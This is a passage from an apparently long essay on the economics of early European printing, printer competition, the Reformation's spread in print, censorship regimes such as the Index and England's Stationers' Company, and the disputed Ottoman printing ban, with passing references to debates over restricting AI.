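Prices also depended on how many printers a city had. Because of transport costs, a printer's main competitors were in the same city, and they often agreed not to compete. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) studied what happened when these agreements broke down. According to their 2017 draft, the data cover nearly 300,000 editions from more than 200 cities between 1454 and 1600, and they identified the firms from names printed in the books.

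Printers moved to places where people wanted books, so comparing cities with many printers to cities with few would be misleading. To find changes in competition that were unrelated to demand, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers. They took the year of death to be the first year a title page named the printer's "widow" or "heirs". This method misses firms that closed when the owner died, so for German-speaking cities they also used a biographical dictionary of printers that includes those cases.

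The deaths of master printers increased competition because heirs could seldom replace their skills and contacts, and families and business partners often went to court over unsold stock. Agreements between firms also tended to end when the people who had made them died. In Venice, the combined company of Nicolas Jenson and John of Cologne broke up when both men died soon after forming it. New local firms usually appeared in the year of a death, and printers from other cities followed a year later. *New media, competition and growth*, an earlier study by Dittmar, found that the dead printer's firm lost a lot of output while the city gained new firms and lasting competition.

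Dittmar and Seabold then estimated in two stages how an extra firm affected a city's output. First, they found that each death in the previous ten years was associated with about one additional firm (0.97), after accounting for how many firms the city had beforehand. Then they used only the change in competition that deaths predicted, and found that an extra firm raised output by 3.6 editions a year, compared with 2.9 when they simply compared different years within the same city and decade. The method assumes that deaths affected output only through competition. An epidemic that killed printers and their customers would violate this assumption, though it would presumably reduce the number of books.

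Readers benefited too. In a summary for LSE Business Review, Dittmar and Seabold report that book prices in a city fell by 25% when one more firm entered, and by more when that firm ended a monopoly. Prices were generally falling by 2.4% a year, a rate at which a 25% drop would take about twelve years. The new firms may not have caused the whole drop, however, because cheaper paper in a city could have both attracted a printer and lowered prices.

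If the 25% figure is even roughly right, it qualifies step 4 of the early-control argument, which holds that wide use removes the first holder's gain. Presses operated across the continent, but a city's only printer could still charge monopoly prices. Removing that advantage required a second printer in the same city, and many cities did not have one.

Competition also influenced which books people could buy, since printers who could not profitably undercut each other tried offering different books. Some printed manuals for merchants on subjects such as bookkeeping. Dittmar and Seabold found that cities that printed more of these manuals grew faster in the sixteenth century, while other books made little difference.

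They also counted, by decade of birth, the people from each German-speaking city who later appeared in the standard German biographical dictionary. The death of a printer of merchants' manuals usually brought in new printers of such manuals. When such a printer died in the decade a group turned twenty, that group included 0.74 more notable people from outside the Church and nobility, compared with an average of 0.40 per city and decade. The researchers found no clear effect on the number of notable clergy and nobles. The timing is uncertain, however, because the estimates for deaths in the decade of the group's birth, and for deaths twenty years before it, are even larger, although too imprecise to support any conclusion.

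### Presses, rivals and the Reformation

The most important case of competition affecting content began in October 1517, when Martin Luther, a friar and professor in Wittenberg, circulated his criticisms of the Church. To measure how far Protestant ideas spread in print, Dittmar and Seabold trained a statistical model to distinguish works by 225 known Catholics from works by 234 known Protestants, using the wording of their titles. Titles were long enough for this to work. One of Luther's, for example, described a defense of his faith "agaynst the pope and the gates of hell". The model correctly identified the religion of known authors 86% of the time.

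A title's wording can mislead, though. The draft's example of a Catholic title in English is by John Old, a Protestant exile who called his belief "catholike" because Protestants also claimed to belong to the true universal Church. The model worked on German and Latin titles, but it could make the same kind of mistake.

Once the Reformation began, printers could have opened shops in cities because those cities were turning Protestant. Dittmar and Seabold therefore measured competition among printers in 1508–17, before Luther was widely known outside Wittenberg, and religious printing in 1518–54. They compared 191 German-speaking cities with others in the same small regions. Cities that had several printers in the earlier period later produced about 265 more Protestant editions than cities that had one. For Catholic editions, the difference was about 3, which is indistinguishable from zero.

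A likely explanation is that city councils were valuable customers for printers, and most councils at first opposed the reformers. A city's only printer risked losing official work by publishing Luther. In a city with several printers, usually only one had the council's business, so the others had less to lose. In Basel, where printers had concentrated on scholarly Latin books, Adam Petri took over the local market for Protestant works. Printers did not need to agree with the reformers to publish them. All five major firms in Strasbourg printed Protestant material, including one run by a committed Catholic, and an Erfurt printer published both Luther and the pope's condemnation of him.

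The estimates based on printers' deaths give less support to the idea that competition helped Protestants in particular. In these estimates, an extra firm added about 134 Protestant editions and 56 Catholic ones, both statistically significant. An extra firm also raised the chance that a city printed at least ten Catholic editions by 22 percentage points, compared with 13 points for ten Protestant ones. Dittmar and Seabold accept that they cannot consistently rule out an equal effect on both sides. It seems safer to conclude that competition increased religious printing generally. This increase was still more useful to the Protestant challengers, because the Church already had a pulpit in every parish.

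Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether having a press at all made a city more likely to become Protestant. Literate, independent cities may have welcomed both printers and reformers, so Rubin used distance from Mainz as an instrument for having a press, as Dittmar did in studying city growth. He found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

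Distance may have affected religion in other ways. Cities near Mainz belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, which divided authority among many princes and self-governing towns. A city council there could adopt the Reformation in a way that a French or Spanish one could not. Rubin's controls reduce this problem but probably do not remove it.

Rubin's 2012 version also gives estimates for earlier dates, of 52.1 points by 1530, 43.6 by 1560 and 28.7 by 1600. The estimated influence of an early press on a city's religion fell by almost half in those seventy years. Rubin suggests that politics and the wider spread of printing became more important. The press had helped the Reformation get started, but in 1555 the Peace of Augsburg allowed most German rulers to decide the religion of their own territories, which left much less for printers to influence.

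### Luther and the English pamphleteers

Luther's success shows how quickly somebody without high office could now find a public. He first circulated his theses privately, and printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel soon produced their own editions. Between 1517 and 1520 he wrote 30 publications that sold more than 300,000 copies, according to figures that Rubin cites, or an average of 10,000 each. He owned no press and Wittenberg was a small, unimportant town. Luther called printing "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace", as quoted by Fourie, in *What is an Incunabulum?*

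Luther was only partly an outsider. He had a university post, and without the protection of the ruler of Saxony he might well have been burned at the stake. Pamphlets typically reached clergy and educated townspeople first, so he also needed preachers to carry his ideas to everybody else. In Zurich, a printer and his workers broke the Lenten fast in the presence of the reformer Huldrych Zwingli. The authorities arrested them, and Zwingli defended them in a sermon that then appeared as a pamphlet.

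German peasants had less success with printing. In 1525 rebels in the south published their demands, the Twelve Articles, which went through many editions within months. This gave the peasants an audience but not the means to make their rulers give way. Luther turned against them, and the princes' armies crushed the revolt.

Something similar happened in England after 1641, when Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the royal court that had enforced controls on printing. The number of titles published rose from fewer than a thousand in 1640 to about four thousand in 1642. George Thomason, a London bookseller, tried to collect everything that appeared and had about 22,000 items by 1661. Most were short, and a craftsman could afford them. King and Parliament used the presses to argue their causes, and so did religious sects and people with no official position.

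The Levellers, a movement that wanted religious toleration and votes for many more men, went furthest in using print to organise. They published petitions, distributed them through London congregations and the army, and collected thousands of signatures. Their best-known writer, John Lilburne, had been an apprentice in the cloth trade. In 1647 the Levellers forced the army's commanders to debate the constitution with them at Putney. Two years later the commanders put down Leveller mutinies and imprisoned the movement's leaders. As in Germany, print did more to bring people into public debate than to change who commanded soldiers.

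### People who gained less

Cheap books were of limited use to people who could not read. Estimates for Germany around 1500 are rough, but perhaps one person in twenty could read, and a much higher share in the towns. The evidence for England is better because Parliament asked adult men to swear an oath in 1641–42, and in the parishes whose records survive, about seven men in ten made a mark instead of signing. Perhaps one woman in ten could sign her name. Counting signatures probably understates the number of readers, since children learned to read first and many left school before they learned to write.

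People who could not read might still hear a pamphlet read aloud in a tavern or a sermon based on one, but they depended on someone else to choose and explain it. This may have increased the influence of preachers and schoolmasters in the short run. Over the following centuries, cheaper books helped raise literacy, particularly in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden, according to research that Rubin cites. Printing therefore helped create many of the readers it needed to become common.

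Latin was another barrier. Printers in the first decades published almost entirely in Latin, so people who could read only their own language had few books available to them. Printing in local languages grew greatly during the sixteenth century. Dittmar found that the share of scientific books in local languages rose from 1% to 60%.

Most Europeans lived in the countryside, which had few schools and almost no printers. Pedlars sold ballads and almanacs in villages, but villagers had far less choice than townspeople and usually paid for transport as well.

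Women appear in the records of the trade mostly as printers' widows. Some ran the business for years, although Dittmar and Seabold note that they had trouble managing workmen and authors because of what people expected of women. A few women published their own work. In 1641 Katherine Chidley, who later supported the Levellers, defended independent congregations in print against a well-known minister. But when women petitioned Parliament in 1649 to release the Leveller leaders, members told them to go home and look after their housework.

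At the other end of society, some educated men prospered. Dittmar collected about 7,000 professors' salaries from seven Italian universities and compared each with a skilled building worker's earnings that year.

| Pay as a multiple of a skilled worker's wage | 1450–74 | 1475–99 | 1525–49 | 1575–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average professor | 1.93 | 2.87 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Median professor | 0.94 | 1.36 | 2.07 | 2.29 |
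| Unskilled worker | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The median professor went from earning slightly less than a skilled worker to earning more than twice as much. Science professors gained most. Their average pay rose from 2.07 to 3.90 times the skilled wage, while other professors' rose from 1.76 to 2.91. Most professors never published anything, so the gain did not go only to authors. Dittmar argues that printing made it easier to build a reputation and for others to judge it, and that universities and rulers then competed harder for talent.

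The link to printing rests largely on timing. Printers reached the main Italian university cities within about five years of each other, so we can't compare these universities with a similar group that had no printing nearby. But salaries had been fairly stable for decades before, and they rose before the Reformation and before Columbus reached America, so neither event can explain the rise.

Printing therefore seems to have widened the gap between the most educated people and everyone else, while narrowing pay gaps among professors. In 1450–74 a professor at the 90th percentile of pay earned 5.3 times as much as the median professor. By 1575–99 this had fallen to 3.4 times.

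Jara-Figueroa and colleagues found a related pattern in Wikipedia biographies. Using distance from Mainz as an instrument, they estimated that cities with a press by 1500 had more births of famous scientists and artists. For political leaders, the estimate was positive but too imprecise to be statistically significant, so a modest effect remains possible. The result is consistent with the idea that printing created new kinds of prominent people but did little to replace the families who governed.

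### Was it the press or the people around it?

Historians disagree about how much of this the press itself caused. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing transformed European thought because it made many copies of the same text available in different places. Scholars no longer had to travel to consult a rare manuscript, and they could compare several authorities side by side and notice contradictions. Readers could report mistakes, and printers could correct them in the next edition, whereas scribes tended to add new ones. Eisenstein called the stability of printed texts "fixity" and considered it essential to the rise of modern science.

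Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that printing did not automatically make texts fixed. Early readers had good reasons to doubt that a printed book was accurate, complete or even by the person named on the title page. In Johns's account, people made books trustworthy through years of work. He focused on seventeenth-century London, where members of the Stationers' Company, the book trade's guild, policed each other's rights to texts, and natural philosophers at the Royal Society developed ways to vouch for what they published.

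Plenty of evidence supports Johns's view of the early trade. Dittmar quotes testimony to the Venetian authorities in 1496 that printers stole proofs from a rival's workmen and rushed out the book before he could finish it. Rubin mentions Johns's point that scribes kept copying books for well over a century after Gutenberg, but answers that what mattered for the Reformation was how fast a press could reproduce a text. This seems right for pamphlets. A buyer of Luther's latest attack on the pope hardly needed every word to be correct, whereas an astronomer using printed tables needed every figure to be. Eisenstein's case is thus strongest where quantity and speed mattered, and Johns's where readers had to rely on the details.

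The work on competition also supports Johns's broader point, although it concerns markets more than trust. Cities with one printer used much the same presses as cities with five, but books were cheaper and Protestant ideas spread further where printers competed.

Dittmar's evidence on science suggests that institutions needed the press as well. He studied 2,202 European cities in half-century periods from 1300 to 1649. Before printing, cities with a university or a royal court were no more likely than others to have an active scientist. After 1450, the probability rose by 18 percentage points more in university cities than elsewhere, and by 15 points more in cities with a court. Neither universities nor the press can explain the change alone, since universities had existed for centuries and many cities had a press without producing any scientists. Dittmar calls these results preliminary and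 notes that printing may also have preserved the names of scientists who would otherwise be forgotten.

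## How did European rulers and the Church restrict printing, and did it work?

Most European governments left printers alone in the fifteenth century. Over the next two hundred years, they required printers to get approval before printing, published lists of forbidden books, gave printers monopolies in return for policing the trade, and kept presses out of colonies. One king banned all printing for a few weeks. These efforts partly worked. In several places printers produced noticeably fewer books by banned authors, and some of the rules lasted for centuries. Many books still got through, which is why people who argue about new technology often treat the efforts as a failure.

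### What rulers and the Church feared

Churchmen believed that a heretical book could harm its readers more than poison could, because a person who died believing a false doctrine might suffer for eternity. Getting scripture wrong was "beyond life-and-death", as The New York Review of Books puts it. On this view, a ruler who let heresy circulate was neglecting his duty to his subjects.

Rulers also feared rebellion and civil war. Few people in the sixteenth century thought a country could have two religions and stay at peace. The German rebels of 1525 had printed their demands, and the French wars between Catholics and Protestants, which began in 1562, killed perhaps two million people or more. In 1570 the pope declared Elizabeth I of England deposed and released her subjects from obeying her, so a Catholic pamphlet could amount to a call for her overthrow. Elizabeth issued eleven proclamations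 against seditious, heretical or libellous works, seven of them between 1570 and 1583, according to Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008).

In *Law Proofing the Future*, which opposes special laws for AI, Dickinson (2026) argues that rulers presented these restrictions as a public good but imposed them to preserve their own power. Both motives were probably real, since Elizabeth could fear a civil war and also dislike criticism. It is much harder to tell whether censorship made war less likely. Spain and the Italian states controlled books strictly and had no large religious war at home. But in the Netherlands, anger at the persecution of Protestants helped start an eighty-year revolt against Spanish rule.

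### Approval before printing

It is easier to stop one manuscript than to find hundreds of printed copies, and popes saw this early. In 1479 Sixtus IV let the head of the University of Cologne punish people who printed or sold heretical books, and in 1501 Alexander VI told German bishops to stop the printing of forbidden works.

Leo X extended the policy to the whole Church in 1515 with the bull *Inter sollicitudines*, which the University of Notre Dame's *Introduction to Inquisition Censorship documents* calls groundbreaking. Papal officials in Rome, and bishops and inquisitors elsewhere, had to examine every new work and sign their approval before anyone printed it. They were supposed to do this promptly and without charge. A printer who ignored the rule faced excommunication, a 100-ducat fine, a year's suspension from the trade and the burning of the books.

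Leo had few means of enforcing this outside his own territory. Bishops needed people to read every manuscript, and they needed local rulers to help them act against printers who didn't submit any. Within three years, German printers were publishing Luther. The bull shows what the Church wanted to control two years before the Reformation, but it did little to prevent the Reformation.

### Lists of banned books

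A list of forbidden books and authors is easier to enforce than a general rule against heresy, because a customs officer can look up a name without judging the theology. The University of Paris published the first formal index of forbidden books in 1544, and Louvain, Portugal, Venice and Spain followed within seven years. In 1559 Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index, which condemned about 1,000 writings. According to *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2023), more than half of these contained nothing against religion, but their authors had left the Catholic faith.

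Printers and booksellers objected strongly, and many scholars thought the list too severe. A papal commission replaced it in 1564 with a revised Index and ten general rules for deciding what to ban. The pope considered this Index binding on all Catholics. Portugal, Bavaria and the southern Netherlands adopted it by royal or princely edict, but France and most of Germany did not, and Spain's inquisitors kept their own list.

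From the 1570s, the Spanish inquisitors also listed passages for owners or officials to cross out, a milder penalty than a ban because the rest of the book could circulate. Their index grew from 72 pages in 1559 to more than a thousand in 1632. According to the University of Notre Dame account, local inquisitors probably did not regularly leaf through such large volumes when they inspected a bookshop or a ship. They relied partly on single-sheet notices posted on church walls, which reminded even people who could not read that they were being watched. The Church did not formally end the Roman Index until 1966, according to Americans United.

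### A total ban in France

In October 1534, French Protestants in Paris and several other towns put up posters attacking the Mass. One reportedly appeared on the door of King Francis I's bedchamber. After more Protestant tracts circulated in January 1535, Francis banned all printing in France, on pain of hanging.

Francis suspended the ban about six weeks later. The Parlement of Paris, the kingdom's chief court, had resisted it, and he proposed instead that twelve approved printers supply the city with the books it needed. That plan also seems to have come to nothing. Universities, courts and churches all used printed books by then, as did the king, who employed printers himself. A complete ban would have hurt all of them to stop a few pamphleteers, who were already breaking the law.

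### England's bargain with its printers

English monarchs controlled the press more cheaply by letting printers profit from enforcing the rules. Henry VIII had required a licence for printing in 1538, as Deazley (2008) describes in *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538*, but he had no organisation that could check every printing house. In 1557, Mary I granted a royal charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade. After that, only its members and people with a separate royal grant could legally print in England.

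A member who obtained the wardens' permission and entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole, permanent right to print it. Authors could not hold this right because they were not members. The wardens' permission was mainly a commercial matter, and a book could also need approval from a bishop or another official.

The charter's preamble includes a complaint about "seditious and heretical books rhymes and treatises", and many historians have concluded that Mary wanted the stationers to act as censors. Deazley (2008) is more doubtful in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*. The guild had asked Henry for a charter in 1542, so the idea was the printers' own. Elizabeth, a Protestant, confirmed the charter in 1559 almost unchanged, including its promise to defend Catholic doctrine, which suggests that neither the Crown nor the guild took the religious wording very seriously.

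Official approval was also rare at first. Of about 1,600 titles that stationers registered between 1557 and 1571, only about fifty had a recorded licence from a bishop or other authority. The share of registered titles with Church approval rose from 3% in the 1560s to 42% in the 1580s. Dickinson describes a system that required licences for all books. The rules did require them, but most printers did not follow the rules in those years.

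Elizabeth made the trade more unequal by granting favoured people privileges for whole classes of books. By 1577 no more than ten stationers controlled the most profitable classes, including Bibles, prayer books, law books, almanacs and the ABC from which children learned to read. Francis Flower, who held the right to the standard Latin grammar, was not a printer and rented the right out for £100 a year. Even a small share of titles can be worth a great deal if they sell every year. In Paris, privileges covered only about 5% of the books printed in 1505–26, according to Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on Marcantonio Sabellico's privilege (1486)*.

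In 1577 the printers without privileges complained that the grants were ruining about 175 of them and making books too expensive. John Wolfe, their unofficial leader, reprinted the protected books and argued that anyone could lawfully print any lawful book, whatever the queen ordered. The authorities imprisoned him in 1582. A year later he admitted his error, and in return the Company made him a member and gave him a share in the rights to the ABC. Another printer, Robert Bourne, told the court of Star Chamber in 1586 that the privileges left the others little to print except ballads and "toyes", which would not keep their families in bread and water.

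That May, the privileged stationers gave the government two reasons to protect them. They argued that nobody would print new books without protection, because the first printer paid the author and other costs, while a rival could copy the text for nothing and undersell him. They also warned that heresy and treason would spread more easily if every man could print than if "onlie knowne men" did. The economic argument had some force for new books, which were risky, but it was much weaker for Bibles and Latin grammars, which had sold steadily for decades.

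Star Chamber's decree of June 1586 required every owner of a press to register it with the Stationers' Company, and it banned presses outside London except in Oxford and Cambridge. Nobody could use a new press until the archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London decided that the number of printers had fallen enough. The two bishops also had to approve books before they were printed. The Company's wardens could search printing houses, seize illegal books and have the presses and type "defaced, melted, sawed in peeces" or broken at a forge.

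The decree also made it an offence to print anything contrary to the Company's rules. A stationer who reprinted another member's title could now face the same royal court as a printer who had worked for a traitor. The government got inspectors it did not have to pay, and the leading stationers got the state's help against their competitors. Poorer printers lost work, towns outside London lost the chance to have a printer, and readers probably paid more. England's monopoly belonged to a company, so it could continue after any member died, whereas the printing monopoly Venice gave to one man in 1469 lapsed at his death.

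### From Star Chamber to 1695

In 1637, as opposition to Charles I's church policy grew, Star Chamber tightened the rules. Nobody could print a book without both a licence and an entry in the Company's register, according to History of Information. The decree also allowed only about twenty master printers and four type founders. It lapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court and control of the press collapsed.

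Parliament's leaders had opposed the king's censorship, but Parliament brought back licensing in June 1643. The stationers had petitioned them for help against unlicensed printers, using much the same arguments as in 1586. The poet John Milton attacked the new rules in *Areopagitica* (1644), which he published without a licence. He argued that censors would suppress truth along with error and that readers grew stronger by judging bad books for themselves. Parliament kept the rules, but civil war made them difficult to enforce.

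After the monarchy returned, its supporters blamed pamphlets for much of what had happened. The Licensing Act of 1662 restored the main rules of the 1637 decree, including the limit of twenty master printers and the Company's register, and also allowed presses in York. Roger L'Estrange, whom Charles II put in charge of the press, had officers search printing houses at night. In 1664 the government executed John Twyn for printing a book that defended rebellion.

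Parliament failed to renew the Act in 1679, during a crisis over whether the king's Catholic brother could inherit the throne. Newspapers and pamphlets multiplied. Parliament revived the Act in 1685 but let it lapse for good in 1695.

The members of the House of Commons who opposed renewal objected mostly to fees, searches, delays at customs and the Company's monopoly, and said little about free speech. The philosopher John Locke had made similar complaints in private, pointing out that Dutch printers sold better editions of the Latin classics for less. Religious and political arguments mattered too, but the bargain of 1586 had become unpopular largely because it harmed people who were not stationers.

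Printers opened in Bristol, Shrewsbury, Exeter and Norwich within about six years, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. Governments still prosecuted authors and printers for seditious libel after publication, and taxed newspapers from 1712. The big London booksellers stayed dominant because they owned the rights to the most valuable titles and had the money to buy more. The legal monopoly had lasted well over a century, which gave its holders time to turn it into property they kept after it ended.

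### Colonies without presses

The Portuguese government allowed almost no printing in Brazil until 1808. Presses had operated in Portugal since the 1480s, and Spain had allowed one in Mexico City by 1539. When Antônio Isidoro da Fonseca, a printer from Lisbon, opened a press in Rio de Janeiro in about 1747, the Crown ordered him to stop and had his equipment sent back. Brazilians could import books that censors in Lisbon had approved, and they copied other texts by hand. The ban ended only when Napoleon's army invaded Portugal and the royal court fled to Rio, where it needed a press.

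Virginia's governor William Berkeley wrote in 1671 that he thanked God the colony had no free schools or printing, because he believed "learning has brought disobedience, and heresy, and sects into the world" and printing had spread them. The lack of a press did not prevent an armed rebellion against him five years later. In 1682 William Nuthead set up a press at Jamestown and began to print the colony's laws. The governor and his council stopped him within months, and the king then banned all printing in Virginia. Nuthead moved to Maryland. From 1690 printing was allowed with the governor's permission, but Virginia had no lasting press until 1730.

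The bans in Virginia and Brazil are among the clearest cases of restriction that worked, at least in keeping out presses. They fit step 3 of the early-control argument well, since a government that already had printing stopped its subjects overseas from getting it. But neither ban had to overcome much demand. Virginia had few towns and its planters bought books from London, so a printer might have struggled there even with permission. Brazil was much larger, and its ban probably made more difference.

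### Did the lists reduce printing?

Until recently, historians relied mostly on individual cases. Becker and colleagues compared the lists with a catalogue of 709,986 editions that European printers produced between 1452 and 1650. They identified 2,118 listed authors, who accounted for 13.5% of the editions.

Authors go out of fashion, so a fall in printing after a ban proves little by itself. The researchers therefore compared how printing changed for listed and unlisted authors. If the chance of a listed author being in print fell from 6% to 4% while an unlisted author's fell from 6% to 5%, they would attribute one percentage point to the list. They included authors and cities with at least 25 editions, and only cities within 500 kilometres of where the list appeared. The comparison usually covered thirty years before and after each list. They also accounted for lasting differences between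 authors and between cities.

The table shows the chance, before the list appeared, that a city's printers published a given listed author in a given decade, and the estimated change afterwards in percentage points. Becker and colleagues separated cities under the same government as the place where the list appeared from other nearby cities.

| List | Same state: before | Same state: change | Other states: before | Other states: change |
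|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 6.5% | −2.1 | 6.6% | −1.3 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 3.6% | −2.5 | 6.8% | −1.0* |
| Venice, 1549 | 3.2% | −3.0 | 6.1% | −1.2 |
| Rome, 1559 | 1.0% | −0.4 | 1.6% | −0.5* |
| Antwerp, 1569 | 2.7% | −0.5* | 4.4% | −0.3* |
| Parma, 1580 | 0.8% | −0.7 | 2.8% | −0.5 |
| Munich, 1582 | 0.9% | −1.2 | 4.0% | −0.2* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

In France the chance fell by about a third, and it fell by much more in the states that issued the Louvain and Venice lists. The lists generally had less effect abroad, where the issuing authority could not punish anyone. Munich's fall is larger than the starting figure because it is measured relative to unlisted authors, whose books must have become more common there.

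The exact sizes of these effects are somewhat uncertain. Many authors appeared on several lists within a few years, so the Louvain or Rome lists may have caused part of the fall that followed the Paris list. Printers who dropped a banned author probably printed others instead, which would raise the figures for unlisted authors and exaggerate the difference between the two groups. The results for the number of editions are also less consistent. For Paris, the estimated fall is about a third and only weakly significant, but the introduction to the same draft gives it as more than two-thirds.

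The small measured effect of the Spanish list of 1551 could understate how well censorship worked in Spain if earlier controls had already kept most of the listed authors out of print. Before the list, the chance of finding a listed author in print was only 0.8%, and it fell by just 0.2 percentage points. Becker and colleagues think the Inquisition had frightened printers away from such authors long before. Spain had also required licences for printing and importing books since 1502, and its printing industry was small.

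### Winners and losers in Venice

The Venetian government resisted papal pressure for decades because it wanted good relations with England and the German Protestant princes. In 1547 Henry VIII died and Emperor Charles V defeated the princes. Venice then needed new allies and set up a court to deal with heresy, as Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2024) recount in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*.

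After 1559, output at Venetian firms that had printed many later-banned books before 1547 fell by about 50% relative to output at firms that had printed few. A comparison with German and Swiss printers suggests that half of this gap was a real decline at the first group of firms, and half came from their rivals printing more as censorship shifted business to them.

The decline began only with the Roman Index of 1559. The Venetian government had apparently dropped its own list of 1549 after the book trade objected, so the large fall that Becker and colleagues find after that list was probably due in large part to the Roman one. Enforcing a list mattered more than publishing it. After 1559, Venetian inspectors searched the customs house, shops and warehouses, fined booksellers and burned their stock.

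Censorship had helped turn London printing into a closed monopoly, but it did not do so in Venice. The exposed firms closed sooner, but the average number of new firms rose from 5.5 a year to 7. The steepest fall was in literature in Italian, although the Church was mainly concerned with religion. Exposed firms even became less likely to publish living writers whom no censor had listed, perhaps because those writers avoided firms with a bad reputation.

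### The effect on scholars

Censorship may also discourage people from writing. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) collected data on nearly 3,000 published scholars from Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1749. They counted each scholar's works in modern library catalogues and checked the names against the Church's lists. The median Italian scholar had 93 publications in 1470–1539 but only 27 in 1680–1749, while the median for Europe as a whole barely changed, from 53 to 51.

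To estimate how much of this decline came from censorship, they built a mathematical model in which books either comply with Church doctrine or are nonconformist. Each generation of authors learns from the books it can find and improves on the best of them. Printers then choose which kind to print, and the Church removes some of the nonconformist books. The model fits the data best if the Church removed 18% of nonconformist books. That was enough to cut the share of nonconformist authors from 52% to 29% by 1680–1749.

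Blasutto and de la Croix (2022), an earlier version with slightly different estimates, shows how mild censorship can have such a large effect. Its equations imply that if *o* is the ratio of nonconformist to compliant books and *β* is the share of nonconformist books that the Church removes, the ratio one period later is (1 − *β*)*o*². The ratio is squared because authors benefit from both the quality and the number of available books. If 51% of books are nonconformist at first and the Church removes 19% of those each period, the nonconformist share falls to 47%, 38% and then 24% over three periods of seventy years. Without censorship, it would rise to 58% over the same time.

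The published article concludes that the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher without censorship. For a scholar with 27 publications, that would mean about 111 publications, rather than 43% more. About half the effect came from talented people choosing safer subjects. By comparison, the logarithm would have been 12% higher if Italian incomes had not fallen.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that success leads so strongly to more success. The model includes falling incomes but not other changes such as the growth of universities and scientific societies in northern Europe. The counts of works in today's catalogues include editions published long after an author's death, which favours writers like Galileo whom later generations admired. The decline in Italian scholarship is well documented, and censorship probably contributed to it, but 43%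 is too precise a figure for its share.

Becker and colleagues found a weaker sign of the same problem across Europe. Cities that printed 1% more forbidden books attracted about 0.04% more famous newcomers in the following decade, so doubling the number of books would correspond to an increase of about 3%. The link was strongest for scholars. Cities that tolerated forbidden books probably tolerated other things that scholars liked, so the books themselves may not have drawn them.

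### How banned books got through

Europe's political divisions were the censors' biggest problem. When theologians in Paris banned a book, printers in Lyon or the Netherlands could still produce it. The Holy Roman Empire had too many governments for the pope to supervise. In 1633 the Inquisition banned Galileo's *Dialogue* and sentenced him to house arrest. A Latin translation of the book appeared in Strasbourg two years later, and in 1638 a Dutch firm in Leiden published his next major book.

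Smugglers then brought books back across the border. William Tyndale printed his English New Testament in Germany in 1526, and merchants hid copies among other cargo. The bishop of London bought as many as he could to burn them. According to the chronicler Edward Hall, Tyndale used the money to pay for a better edition.

Printers also lied about where and when they had worked. In 1584 John Wolfe, the former rebel of the London trade, printed Machiavelli's banned works in Italian and gave Palermo as the place of printing on the title page. Braida notes in *Literature in the Hands of Censors* that Italian printers put false dates on editions of Ovid and Catullus, whom censors considered obscene. Printers could also move a small press. In 1588–89 English Puritans carried theirs from one country house to another while printing a series of satires on the bishops under the name Martin Marprelate.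 Officials caught the printers within a year, but by then people all over the country had read the pamphlets.

For reasons like these, some historians think censorship hardly mattered. Henry Kamen argues that even the Spanish Inquisition's censorship was never very effective, and the Catholic Herald's review of *The Index of Prohibited Books*, a history by Robin Vose, describes an impossible struggle to keep up with the presses. They are right if success means keeping every copy from every reader, since a determined scholar with money could usually find a forbidden book. But a ruler could still achieve a good deal by making such books scarce, expensive and dangerous to own, particularly for people who could read only one language and had never heard of the author.

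Restriction worked best where printers had a lot to lose and one government controlled the ports. By the late 1550s, even well-informed printers in Antwerp could not get around Spanish censorship, according to Reading Religion's review of *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands*. Antwerp was the obvious place to print for Spanish readers, but the king of Spain also ruled the city.

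Printers there could do better by cooperating with the Church. The University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* reports that Christophe Plantin of Antwerp published more than forty editions of one officially approved prayer book. He also printed the standard missal for customers across the Catholic world. Plantin opened his business a century after Gutenberg and owed much of his success to the Church's approval.

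## Why did printing spread late in the Ottoman Empire and narrowly in Korea?

European rulers mostly tried to control presses that were already running. According to a familiar story, the Ottoman sultans instead stopped printing before it began. In this account, Bayezid II banned it in 1485 on pain of death, his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and no Muslim printed a book in Istanbul until the 1720s, by which time the empire had fallen behind Europe. Opponents of restrictions on new technology often repeat this story, and LeCun has used it to argue against restricting AI.

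Koreans were printing with metal type before Gutenberg was born, and their kings paid for the foundries. But for centuries most of the books printed this way went to officials and schools, and few were for sale.

### The missing orders

Historians have never found either sultan's order. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the claim to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, a priest and geographer. Thevet wrote that Bayezid had forbidden the Turks to use printed books in 1483 and that Selim had confirmed the order in 1515. He offered no evidence and was writing a century after the supposed first order. Blair (2023), who taught Schwartz book history, adds that Thevet knew no Arabic and that another man sued him for publishing a travel account without crediting its real author.

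Later writers copied the claim and altered it. Thevet described a ban on using printed books, but most accounts now describe a ban on printing them. The date has changed too, from 1483 in Thevet's book to 1484 in History of Information's *Sultan Bayezid II Prohibits Turks from Printing* and 1485 in many other accounts. In the late eighteenth century, an official at the French royal library cited Selim's order from manuscript notes that nobody has since identified, and Schwartz suspected that Thevet was the source there too. The story was useful to Europeans who wanted to explain the East's supposed inferiority, and to nineteenth-century Ottoman historians who wanted to limit the influence of religion.

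Two genuine decrees about printing survive from before 1730, and neither is a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two Italian merchants who imported printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people had been seizing their goods and paying little or nothing. In 1727 Ahmed III permitted a Turkish press. Count Luigi Marsigli, an Italian who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war and spoke their language, also denied that the Turks were forbidden to print.

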